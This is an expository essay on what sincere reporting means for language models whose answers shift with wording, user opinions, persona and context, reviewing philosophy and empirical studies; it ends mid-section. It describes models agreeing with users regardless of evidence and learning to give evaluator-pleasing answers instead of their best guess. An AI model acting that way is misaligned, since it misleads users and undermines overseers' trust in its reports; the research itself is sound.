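# Sincere reporting by language models whose answers change with the prompt

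## Why sincere reporting is thought to cost little

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people often ask them factual questions. The same model may give a different answer to what seems to be the same question if the wording, the earlier conversation, or the character it is instructed to play changes.

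This instability challenges a common view about honesty in AI, which is that finding out the truth takes work but saying what one already believes takes hardly any, so honesty should be easy for any AI system that is good at anything else. The view assumes that the system already believes something. A model whose answer to a question changes with the prompt may have no single belief to report, and then it is unclear what honesty would require of it or how difficult that would be.

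### Sincerity and accuracy

The distinction behind the common view comes from philosophical work on human speakers. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams named two "virtues of truth": Accuracy, which is doing one's best to acquire true beliefs, and Sincerity, which is letting what one says reveal what one believes. Colin McGinn's 2003 review in The New York Review of Books describes how much work Accuracy takes: collecting the best evidence one reasonably can, weighing it impartially, staying open to counter-evidence and resisting wishful thinking. Peter Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, calls this work an "investment", whereas Sincerity is sharing what one believes.

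A person can be sincere without having accurate beliefs, and vice versa, as McGinn shows with the example of a cigarette company executive. The executive may know how harmful the product is and refuse to admit it. Or he may have wishfully ignored the evidence, and so sincerely say that cigarettes are harmless.

Even careful people get things wrong. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines someone who shouts a warning about a bear when an enemy fighter in a convincing bear suit approaches. The shout is sincere, and the person may have looked as carefully as anyone could, but the warning is false. Williams was describing traits of character, so for him careful effort was enough for accuracy. When people consult a machine for answers, the result matters more than the effort. Accuracy can then simply mean having true beliefs, which takes evidence and inference, and sincerity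 can mean saying what one believes, whether or not it is true.

Williams argues that sincerity normally takes little effort. In his simplest case, someone looks out of the window, sees rain, and would say "It's raining" if asked. They can choose whether to speak, but not which sentence comes to mind. "Sincerity at the most basic level is simply openness, a lack of inhibition," he writes. A liar has to do more, because he must hold back the natural sentence and replace it with another. A sincere speaker therefore does not normally have to investigate what he believes before he says it, though Williams allows for harder cases in which a person settles what to believe only when asked.

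Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, disputes much of this account but accepts that sincerity is the default. People need no special motive to say what they think, but saying something else calls for an explanation. He adds that the explanation can be innocent. For example, a student in an exam may set out the lecturer's view of the causes of the American Civil War without believing any of it or deceiving anyone.

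Honesty can require giving up an advantage. McGinn describes spotting an acquaintance's missing $100 bill under a plate and owning up, when a quick lie would have made him $100 richer. But the claim in this section is that a sincere report takes little work to produce, and that could be true even when the speaker would gain a lot by lying.

### The same distinction for AI systems

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the corresponding lines for AI systems. They defined three properties:

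- A system is *honest* if it states something only when it believes it.
- A system is *undeluded* if it believes something only when it is true.
- A system is *truthful* if it states something only when it is true.

"Honest" here is sincerity under another name, and "undeluded" is accuracy. A system with both properties is automatically truthful: if every statement matches a belief and every belief matches the world, every statement matches the world. A system that mistakes a plane for a bird and says "It's a bird" is honest, but it is neither undeluded nor truthful. (Williams used "truthfulness" for his two virtues taken together, so the word shifts its meaning between the philosophy and the AI literature.)

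Evans and colleagues expected honesty to be more fully achievable than truthfulness. Making many statements without ever being wrong is extremely hard, so they were willing to call a system truthful if it rarely stated falsehoods. They reserved "honest" for completely honest systems, because building one might be possible. Still, they recommended that public standards for AI aim first at truthfulness. One reason was that they found it unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model like OpenAI's GPT-3 had. Another was a loophole they called "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for stating a falsehood and for being honest, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

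Researchers still define honesty and lying in terms of belief. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count a model as lying when it generates statements it believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models stay honest under pressure to lie, and it measures whether their statements are consistent with their beliefs.

### The cheapness argument

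With these terms in place, the common view becomes a short argument, which can go by the name of the cheapness argument:

1. Accuracy is costly. An agent gets true beliefs by gathering evidence and drawing inferences from it.
2. An agent that acts well has already paid that cost. To act well it needs a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what causes what.
3. A sincere report only has to match what the world model already contains.
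4. So sincerity adds almost nothing to the cost of acting well.

An early version of this argument appears in an online discussion, *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?*, where one contributor observes that the agent is "already using the desired concept instrumentally" and gives a malevolent agent as an example. Even a hostile system has to predict the world correctly to achieve its goals, so it already has the knowledge it would need to answer honestly, whether or not it does so.

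*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt to support the claim that good action requires a world model. Roughly, the closer an agent comes to acting optimally under every possible change to its environment, the closer its internal model must be to the environment's true causal structure. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its own payoff. Actual language models do not act optimally under every change, so for them the theorem only makes the claim plausible.

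The same paper illustrates the whole argument well. It is about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. Its running example is a weather reporter, a system that receives a question and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Some questions are about the measurements, and others are about sunshine, which no instrument at the station records. Sunshine affects the measurements, so a system that has learned how the weather works can infer something about it. The developers see only the same report, so they cannot directly mark answers about sunshine right or wrong.

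Friedl and colleagues then define an honest answer. Write Y for whatever the question is about. The answer y is honest if no other value has a higher probability

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes),

where the agent's own model of the world supplies the probabilities. In words, the honest answer is the agent's best guess. If its model gives 0.6 to sunshine, 0.2 to rain and 0.2 to fog, the honest answer is "The sun is shining." The definition fits questions that call for a single answer. A question about the agent's confidence would need a different one, in which the honest reply is the 0.6 itself.

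Suppose the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day. Once a capable weather reporter learns of the fault, it stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is. All of that work goes toward accuracy. Sincerity then requires one more step, which is to output the estimate.

The same paper describes two football referees who are honest but wrong. One trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, and passes on one of their rare mistakes. The other wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. To avoid these errors, the first would have needed better information and the second a more accurate view of his colleagues, and getting either would have taken some effort. Neither needed to do anything more to be sincere. In this sense, according to the paper, "honesty is always attainable", even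 for agents that know little.

Even if an agent can report sincerely, it may be hard for developers to train it to do so. The paper's main result is that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback during training is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would accept, and the difference shows only later, on questions that the evaluators get wrong. Sincere reporting would still take the agent little effort, because an agent that predicts its evaluators' opinion could have given its own best guess with no more work, and probably with less. But the result shows that developers can't infer from this that sincerity will be easy to train.

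### How a language model produces an answer

The weather reporter is an invented, simplified example. A language model processes text in units that are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every unit that could come next. The software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers.

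A model's *context* is the single stretch of text it receives before it answers, made up of the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the question. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers it acquired in training, which normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Here, an *instance* means the weights together with one particular context. A *stated answer* is what the model outputs in response to one question in one prompt, whether or not the model believes it.

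In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts a large body of text well, much of it from the web. The people who wrote that text disagree with each other and are often mistaken, so to predict it well, the model must continue each kind of text in its own manner, mistakes included. Evans and colleagues noted that GPT-3 would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, though a prompt asking for accurate answers helped a good deal. So at this stage, the probability a model assigns to the next word is not the probability that something is true. If the text so far is a conversation with a badly informed person, the most likely continuation may be a false statement.

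After pretraining, developers train the model further on example conversations and reward the kinds of answers they want. The resulting model usually speaks by default as a helpful assistant. This character is a *persona*, and an instruction can replace it with another, such as a Victorian engineer or a salesman. Like Moran's examination student, a model playing a salesman need not believe what it outputs, and it is not obvious that the default assistant is fundamentally different.

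### Which answer would a sincere report match?

The premise that a sincere report only has to match the world model seems harmless in the weather example because Friedl and colleagues give the weather reporter exactly one model to match. They say openly that they assume the system "in some sense" knows and believes things about its environment, and they represent those beliefs as a single causal model. They also acknowledge that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief and that ascribing beliefs to machines is controversial. This simplification is reasonable for a paper about training. The argument that sincere reporting requires little depends on it much more heavily, because a report cannot match a belief that does not exist or several conflicting beliefs at once.

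Ordinary accounts of sincerity make the same assumption. In *Straight talk*, Eriksson (2009) says the orthodox view among philosophers is that a speech act is sincere if and only if it expresses a state of mind the speaker has. He also discusses people who misjudge their own states, like a man who says he likes cherries because he wrongly believes he does. That man has a definite attitude to cherries that he has failed to notice, but the worry is that a language model may have no definite attitude at all.

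If that worry is justified, the definition of honesty in *Truthful AI* gives odd results. It would count a system that believes nothing as dishonest whenever it makes a statement, and a system that somehow believes both a claim and its denial as honest whichever one it states. Neither result helps determine what the system should say.

A model may have a single belief even if its answers change. The weather reporter answers differently on different days because it receives different reports, but it uses the same world model throughout. The difficulty arises when the answer changes even though nothing relevant to the question has changed.

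For example, someone might ask a model in three separate conversations for probabilities about when a certain bridge was finished.

| Question put to the model | Stated answer | Probability for "before 1900" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the bridge finished before 1900? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Was the bridge finished in 1900 or later? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Was it finished before 1900? (after the user says they think it was later) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

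Suppose the model gives the same number every time a prompt is repeated, which rules out sampling as the cause. The gap between 0.80 and 0.60 then comes from wording alone, and a single degree of belief about whether the bridge was finished before 1900 cannot be both numbers. The drop to 0.25 after the user's remark is harder to judge. The user might live near the bridge and know its history, in which case the remark is evidence and some change in the answer is justified. Or the model may simply be agreeing with the user.

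Asking for a best guess instead of a number leaves the same problem. The model's best guess is "before 1900" in the first two conversations and "1900 or later" in the last.

It is unclear which number a sincere model should report. One reason to report 0.80 is that it answers the question in the form the person asked. But 0.60 comes from an equally natural way of asking, and 0.25 takes the most information into account, if the user's opinion counts as information. An average of the three would be a number that the model didn't give in any of the conversations. The model could also decline to pick one and tell the user that its answer depends on how they ask.

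Looking up the date would show which of the three answers was most accurate, but not which of them, if any, the model believed. If the records show that the bridge opened in 1894, for example, the most accurate answer was 0.80, but the model may not have believed it.

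## How answers to the same question change with wording, context and persona

In the bridge example, reversing the question gave the model no new information, but the user's opinion may have. A change to a prompt is *evidence-bearing* if it gives the model information that should alter a reasonable person's view of the answer, and *evidence-free* if it doesn't. A model with one settled belief may well answer differently after an evidence-bearing change, as the weather reporter does, but should give the same answer after an evidence-free one.

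| What changes | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The user asks "Was the bridge finished before 1900?" five times | No |
| Wording | "Was the bridge completed before 1900?" | No |
| Direction | "Was the bridge finished in 1900 or later?" | The two probabilities should add up to 1 |
| The user's stated view | "I think it was later." | It depends on how the user would know |
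| Earlier text in the context | The user pastes in a history of the town | It depends on what the history contains |
| The person asking | "I'm a nurse." | No |
| The model's persona | "Answer as a Victorian engineer." | The answer may be a performance |
| The kind of reply | A bet on the date instead of a probability | The bet should follow from the probability |

### Repeating and rewording the question

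The strongest models' answers vary little from random sampling, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), models answered each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test five times. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of the questions, compared with 35–45% for small models. When a leading model was wrong, it usually chose the same wrong option every time. Using GPT-5's most common answer out of five, instead of its first, corrected only 18 answers.

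A model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated may still change its answer when the question is reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using 13 models, two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question, discarded those nearly identical to the original, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. They also switched off random sampling.

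Paraphrasing the questions typically changed average accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points. But for some models, answers to paraphrases of the same question received different marks in up to 47% of the sets. On up to 23% of questions, the mark for the original wording differed from the most common mark across the set. These changes largely cancel out in the average because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right.

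Each answer to the factual questions was marked "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". On one set, GPT-3.5 got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority across paraphrases, yet its mark changed on 21.8% of the questions, so some of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. This marking also hides some disagreement, because two different wrong answers are both marked "incorrect". Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of the paraphrases they checked asked exactly the same thing as the original. A few probably did change the question, but the conclusions held up under stricter checks.

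Some rewordings change a model's answers much more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that when a model labeled data, rearranging the clauses of the instructions shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could have been chance.

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes-or-no questions in four ways: replacing a word with a synonym or with its opposite, adding a phrase that invites agreement, or adding a stronger phrase of that kind. Many models said "yes" more often when the question invited agreement, and replacing a word with its opposite caused particular trouble. Some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining, and later training did not fully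 remove them.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, compared five phrasings of each question, including "do you agree" and "don't you agree", and found that models leaned towards "no" whether or not it meant agreement. The two results are compatible if models favour the words "yes" or "no" for reasons unrelated to the question, and if this preference depends on the phrasing. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reached a similar conclusion about moral dilemmas, where the bias had looked like a shift in moral judgment. If that's right, a model could have a stable view even when the answer format distorts how it reports that view.

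The problem also occurs outside yes-or-no formats. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models questions about the ordinary meaning of words, like those judges face when they interpret a law, each in nine different ways. Every model in the study gave inconsistent answers across the nine versions.

### Reversing the question

Reversed questions test *coherence*, which is how well a set of answers agrees with logic and the rules of probability. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, showed models a problem with several possible answers and asked which were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. A model that answers coherently should put every option in exactly one of the two lists.

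One of Ahn and Yin's problems is to find the largest whole number n such that 101 × n² is at most 10,000. The options are A) 7, B) 8, C) 9, D) 10 and E) 11. The answer is C, since 101 × 9² is 8,181 and 101 × 10² is 10,100. When Ahn and Yin asked GPT-4 for the correct answers, it picked C. When they asked for the incorrect ones, it listed C, D and E.

To score this, they compare the options the model called correct with the options it left out of its "incorrect" list. The similarity of the two sets is

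F1 = 2 × (number of options in both sets) / (size of the first set + size of the second),

and the inconsistency score is 1 − F1. In the example, the first set is {C} and the second is {A, B}. They have nothing in common, so the inconsistency is 1, the maximum. If GPT-4 had listed only D and E as incorrect, the second set would have been {A, B, C}. F1 would then have been 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, and so would the inconsistency.

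Across three datasets, GPT-4 averaged about 40%, and five open models ranged from about 60% to 80%. A model also scores badly if it starts listing wrong options and stops too early, as in the second calculation, so these aren't percentages of questions on which a model contradicts itself outright.

Rephrasing the two prompts or running them five times changed the scores only slightly, so the effect is systematic. But it may have more to do with the word "incorrect" than with mathematics. Across the six models, the scores correlated at 0.67 with error rates on a separate test of understanding negation. GPT-4's inconsistency also fell when the prompt included a reminder that the incorrect options are the ones that aren't correct, and when it included the reasoning behind each option. A model that misreads the reversed question may still have a definite view about which answer is right.

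*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of other texts, using a positive and a negated version of each question. The models' verdicts differed significantly between the two versions, and model families leaned in different directions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that assign different dates to the same event, and models that answer "before" more often than "after" when comparing two events. The inconsistent dates may mean that the models lack a settled view of when the event happened, but the tendency to answer "before" looks more like a preference for the word.

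### Opinions and challenges from the user

A user's stated belief may be evidence, and how strong it is depends on how the user words it. A claim introduced with "according to the World Factbook" should count for more than one introduced with "my brother believes".

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured how much the form of a false claim affects whether models accept it. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. They then asked 18 models, with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, whether the true claim was correct and whether the false one was. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood.

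The pattern partly resembles sensible weighing of evidence. Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms, while reports of someone else's belief and claims hedged with "might" were among the least. But commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") were also especially persuasive, and so was talking to the model as if to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), even though a childish tone provides no evidence for the claim.

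Users also push back after the model has answered. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, compiled eight kinds of challenge to test models whose first answer was correct. An expert's claim that the answer is wrong gives the model some evidence of a mistake, but "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer" gives it almost none.

Even a weak challenge can justify some changes of answer. If a user says that an answer is wrong, a model that follows the evidence should first give up the answers it was least sure of. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested for this pattern in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* by measuring each model's confidence in its first answer, telling it that the answer was incorrect, and recording whether it kept the answer. A score of +1 means that the rate at which the model kept its answers always rose with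 its confidence, and −1 means that the rate always fell.

GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four datasets and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Scores differed widely between subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on short factual questions by one measure of confidence and +0.64 by another, so some of the apparent inconsistency depends on how one measures confidence.

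### Long conversations and reading

Long contexts are harder to judge because they usually contain arguments and information. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them discuss or read something, and then asked the question again. They use "beliefs" to mean what models say and do, and leave open whether this matches anything inside the model.

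The discussions were about moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. Two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. After debates, GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with information, the rates were 72.7% and 27.2%. Different models often disagree on these questions, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

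A 54.7% shift is not automatically a fault, because it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. But if GPT-5 had been weighing evidence, information should have moved it much more than appeals to empathy or to what prominent people think. It changed its answer in 65.7% of cases after appeals to empathy and 64.4% after references to prominent people, not far below the 72.7% for information. When it rated its agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, appeals to values moved it further than information did.

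Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by authors with political leanings, and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When GPT-5 searched for material on the topics itself, the rate was only 1.7%. The difference makes some sense, because a long text from one side may contain good arguments but leave out the replies. The problem is that a model's position may then depend on which text it happened to read.

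Geng and colleagues also gave models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. After debates, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases. Its stated answers changed early in a conversation, but its actions kept shifting as the conversation went on.

With arguments about morality, nobody can say exactly how far a model should move. With measurements, probability theory gives an answer. Pal and colleagues used medical records and showed models some of a patient's measurements, X, before revealing the rest, E. They asked for the probability of diabetes, D, before and after. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes. By Bayes' rule, the second probability should be

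P(D | X, E) = P(E | D, X) P(D | X) / [P(E | D, X) P(D | X) + P(E | not D, X) P(not D | X)].

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.4 that a patient has diabetes, and gives the new measurements a probability of 0.3 if the patient has diabetes and 0.1 if not. Its probability of diabetes should then rise to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.06), or about 0.67.

The models usually gave a different probability from the one that followed from their own numbers. The average squared gap between the two was 0.06 for Llama, the most consistent of the seven models, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A constant gap of about 0.24 would give Llama's score.

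Part of this gap may come from how hard it is to estimate the likelihood of a set of measurements, which most doctors would also struggle to do. But Pal and colleagues also compared the probabilities with the actual diagnoses, and every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis worse after seeing the extra measurements. So even when a change to the prompt adds relevant evidence, the new answer may not be a proper update.

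### Who is asking, and who is answering

A user may mention who they are without giving any evidence about the answer. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions, with and without a description of the person asking. On PubMedQA, which contains biomedical research questions, descriptions unrelated to the subject reduced accuracy by up to 55% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% correct to 27%. When the description fitted the subject, almost all the models became more accurate.

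A medical trial's findings do not depend on who asks about them. The description might help a model interpret an ambiguous question, but that could hardly explain such a large loss.

Some variation between users is compatible with sincerity, just as a teacher can tell a child and a colleague different things about the same war and believe all of it. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared factual answers given to different kinds of people with repeated answers given to the same kind of person. For most models, the answers differed more between kinds of people than between repetitions. The differences were mostly in emphasis and choice of facts, while the people, places and organisations mentioned stayed largely the same.

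In both studies, the persona described the user. When a prompt assigns a persona to the model itself, a changed answer is even harder to interpret, because the model may only be playing the part. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether anything else has changed, so some examine the model's internal activity during role-play.

### Stated probabilities and bets

People sometimes test whether someone believes a claim by offering a bet on it. Pal and colleagues did this with models, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked a model for the probability of an event. Then they gave it the market's probability and some capital and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

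The right bet depends on the goal. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market price is 0.5. To maximise its expected money, it should put everything on "yes". To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises heavy losses more, it should stake

(0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

of its capital on "yes". In both cases it should bet on "yes".

The models bet on the side that matched their stated probability at most 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so a general inability to bet doesn't explain the result.

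A model might reasonably treat a market price as evidence and revise its probability, which would justify a smaller bet. But a model that starts at 0.7 and moves towards a market price of 0.5 still has no reason to bet on "no" unless its probability falls below 0.5.

When Pal and colleagues changed the goal, the direction of each model's bets stayed much the same, with correlations of around 85–90%. A model can therefore give one consistent set of answers when asked for probabilities and another when asked to bet. Consistency within one format doesn't establish which set, if either, reflects what the model believes.

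### Familiar and controversial subjects

Models' answers vary more on some subjects than on others. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true. They then asked again after placing 100 other statements in the context. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as one that puts the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others were about invented places that probably weren't in the models' training data, such as "Norminsk" in "Jamoates".

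Statements about invented places generally changed more answers. Models often stopped calling more than half of the true statements true, although nothing about Norminsk bears on where Surat is. Some models may have concluded that the whole conversation was about an imaginary world, since "neither true nor false" was an available answer. In this design, "familiar" describes the added statements, not the facts being tested. But an exploratory look at the true statements that models stopped calling true suggested that familiarity with the tested facts matters too, since those statements repeatedly involved ambiguity, technical terms and obscure concepts.

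Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that large models also answer less consistently on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, they put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several models and compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Overall, large models were fairly consistent, and at least as consistent as the 165 human participants.

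Most of us would say that those participants had beliefs about many of the topics. Some variation across wordings is therefore evidently compatible with having a belief, though it is harder to say how much.

### What has improved in newer and larger models

Stronger models answer the same question more consistently, as the law school test shows. In the tests by Du and colleagues, larger models also followed users' false statements less often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did so less often than models that were only pretrained.

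Progress on rewording is less clear. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing a set of school mathematics problems lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 5.4 points for the largest, which has over 50 times as many weights, and 4.3 points for GPT-4.1. On the reversed questions, GPT-4 did best, but Llama 3.3 70B was less consistent than the much smaller Llama 3 8B on one of the three datasets. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

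The broadest evidence on recent models is about agreement with the user. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models directly for self-consistency, lists prioritizing agreement as one of the failures that persist in the largest models. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models, including some released in early October 2026, on 20 personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Each model had to answer yes or no to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), a confident one ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh also asked about the alternative name, so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

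On average, models agreed with 48% of the neutral questions, 41% of the confident ones and 68% of the tentative ones. Older models tended to agree more after "right?" than after the neutral question, while newer ones tended to agree less. The effect of "right?" went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Parikh found that this apparent growth in independence depends on the form of the request. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was on average 24 points higher than with the neutral question. It rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those whose agreement fell most with the "right?" wording. The trend across generations also disappeared when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", because older models then also agreed less with the "right?" wording than with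 the neutral question.

A user's preference is a fair reason to favour a name for their own cat, so a model's answer can reasonably shift towards it. But "right?" and "I've settled on Luna" express much the same preference, so that preference can't justify a shift towards Luna in one case and away from it in the other. The tentative "maybe?" is less clear-cut, because a model might read it as asking only whether Luna could be the better choice, and say yes for both names.

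Some of this variation comes from training after pretraining. Parikh tested four open models at several stages of training. Before the later training, the models showed no clear difference in how often they agreed with "maybe?" and "right?". After it, they agreed with "maybe?" 10 to 28 points more often than with "right?". Moore and colleagues had found a related pattern on value questions. The pretrained version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent across related questions than the version trained further for use as an assistant.

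## What sincerity requires when a speaker has no settled belief

Small changes to a question also change people's answers, and survey researchers have studied this for decades. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a Cold War experiment on whether the United States should admit communist reporters. Interviewers put this question directly to half of the sample, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that half then said yes to communist reporters.

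If the two halves were alike, at least 36 in every 100 people would have answered differently if the interview had gone the other way. Suppose Ruth is one of them. She says no to communist reporters if the interviewer asks about them first, and yes if he asks about American reporters first. She isn't lying or joking in either case, and the interviewer tells her nothing she didn't know. The question about American reporters probably just reminds her that a fair rule would apply to both countries.

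Ruth is in much the same position as a language model whose answer changes with the prompt, except that we can be more confident that she has beliefs of some kind. Whether she is sincere depends on what, if anything, she believes about communist reporters, and on what makes an assertion sincere.

### Why people's answers change

Ruth is not unusual. In January and June 1980, researchers asked the same Americans whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia or be tougher. The table shows the percentage of people who gave each pair of answers.

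| | January: cooperate | January: middle | January: tougher | January: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: cooperate | 25 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| June: middle | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| June: tougher | 5 | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| June: unsure | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and Zaller and Feldman estimate that about 30% could have done so by chance. Most of the others moved into or out of the middle or "unsure" groups, but 13% switched sides. Some of them may have had good reasons to change their minds, but studies that interviewed the same people three or five times suggest that nearly all such changes are random.

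As Zaller and Feldman recount, the political scientist Philip Converse proposed in 1964 that survey answers vary because many people have no real opinion on the questions and politely pick an answer almost at random. Large parts of the electorate, he wrote, "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even about issues that political elites have fought over for years. Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have stable "true attitudes", and that their answers vary because vague questions make it hard to fit those attitudes to the options.

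Zaller and Feldman find both explanations incomplete. The only known way to recognise a firm attitude is by the stability of a person's answers, but that stability is what the attitude is supposed to explain. Researchers also estimate that "measurement error" makes up half or more of the variation in people's answers, so an explanation that relies on it should say what the error consists of. Converse's explanation also has trouble accounting for the effects of question wording and order, which occur among sophisticated people as well as among those who might plausibly have no opinion.

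Their alternative is that most people have a mix of *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and that these often conflict. When asked a question, people recall a few considerations, especially ones that the interview or recent events have brought to mind, and answer on that basis. One of their examples is Vincent Sartori, whom Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length for a 1981 study of attitudes to equality. He thought that the rich mostly didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats". He had several opinions about whether the government should guarantee people an income, but they conflicted, so he could not decide.

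A simple calculation shows how unstable this can make an answer. Suppose someone has ten considerations about an issue, six in favour and four against, and answers according to whichever comes to mind first. If each is equally likely to come first, she says yes 60% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer in two separate interviews is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

If she recalls three considerations each time and goes with the majority, she says yes two thirds of the time, and the chance that she gives the same answer twice rises only to 0.56. But if she recalls all ten and gives them equal weight, she says yes every time.

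In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) looked directly for conflicting considerations. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May and reached 360 of them again in June. They asked about a guaranteed standard of living, aid to black Americans, and government services. Half of the participants said what came to mind about each question and then answered it. The other half answered first and said just afterwards what they had been thinking. About 40% gave reasons on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two thirds did so over the two interviews.

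The answers in this study were unusually stable. Zaller and Feldman thought this was partly because the interviews were close together and partly because people had to talk the issues through. If they're right, a minute of thought may be enough to make an answer more stable. But everyone in the study had to talk the issues through, so there was no comparison group.

In a later paper, Zaller acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. But it still seems the most natural explanation of Ruth's answers: she has a reason to keep communist reporters out and a reason to let them in, and the order of the questions affects which one she thinks of.

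### Matching a belief

The simplest account of sincerity is that an assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it. *Truthful AI* relies on this account when it defines an honest system as one that states only what it believes.

Its verdict on Ruth depends on which explanation of her answers is correct. If she has a true attitude that one of the interviews fails to bring out, then only one of her answers is sincere, although she gives both in the same spirit and could not say which one is. If she has no attitude at all, neither answer is sincere. If she has conflicting considerations, she could sincerely report each of them, such as "I worry about propaganda" or "It should be the same for both sides." But a plain yes or no would still not express a belief, because she has not yet formed one about whether to admit the reporters.

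These verdicts seem harsh. Most people would say that Ruth was confused or hadn't thought about the issue enough, but not that she was insincere.

Moran rejects the matching account for a different reason, which is that people can be wrong about their own minds. A man might repress his belief that he is a coward and think he is brave. If he tells his boss that he is a coward to get out of a dangerous job, his words match his actual belief, but he is insincere because he thinks he is lying. If he said that he was brave, he would be sincere even though he believes the opposite. So for Moran, a match with the speaker's belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for sincerity.

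### Saying what one takes oneself to believe

Moran's own test of sincerity is whether the speaker asserts what she *takes herself* to believe. The philosopher D. H. Mellor had proposed much the same test, that a sincere speaker says what she believes she believes.

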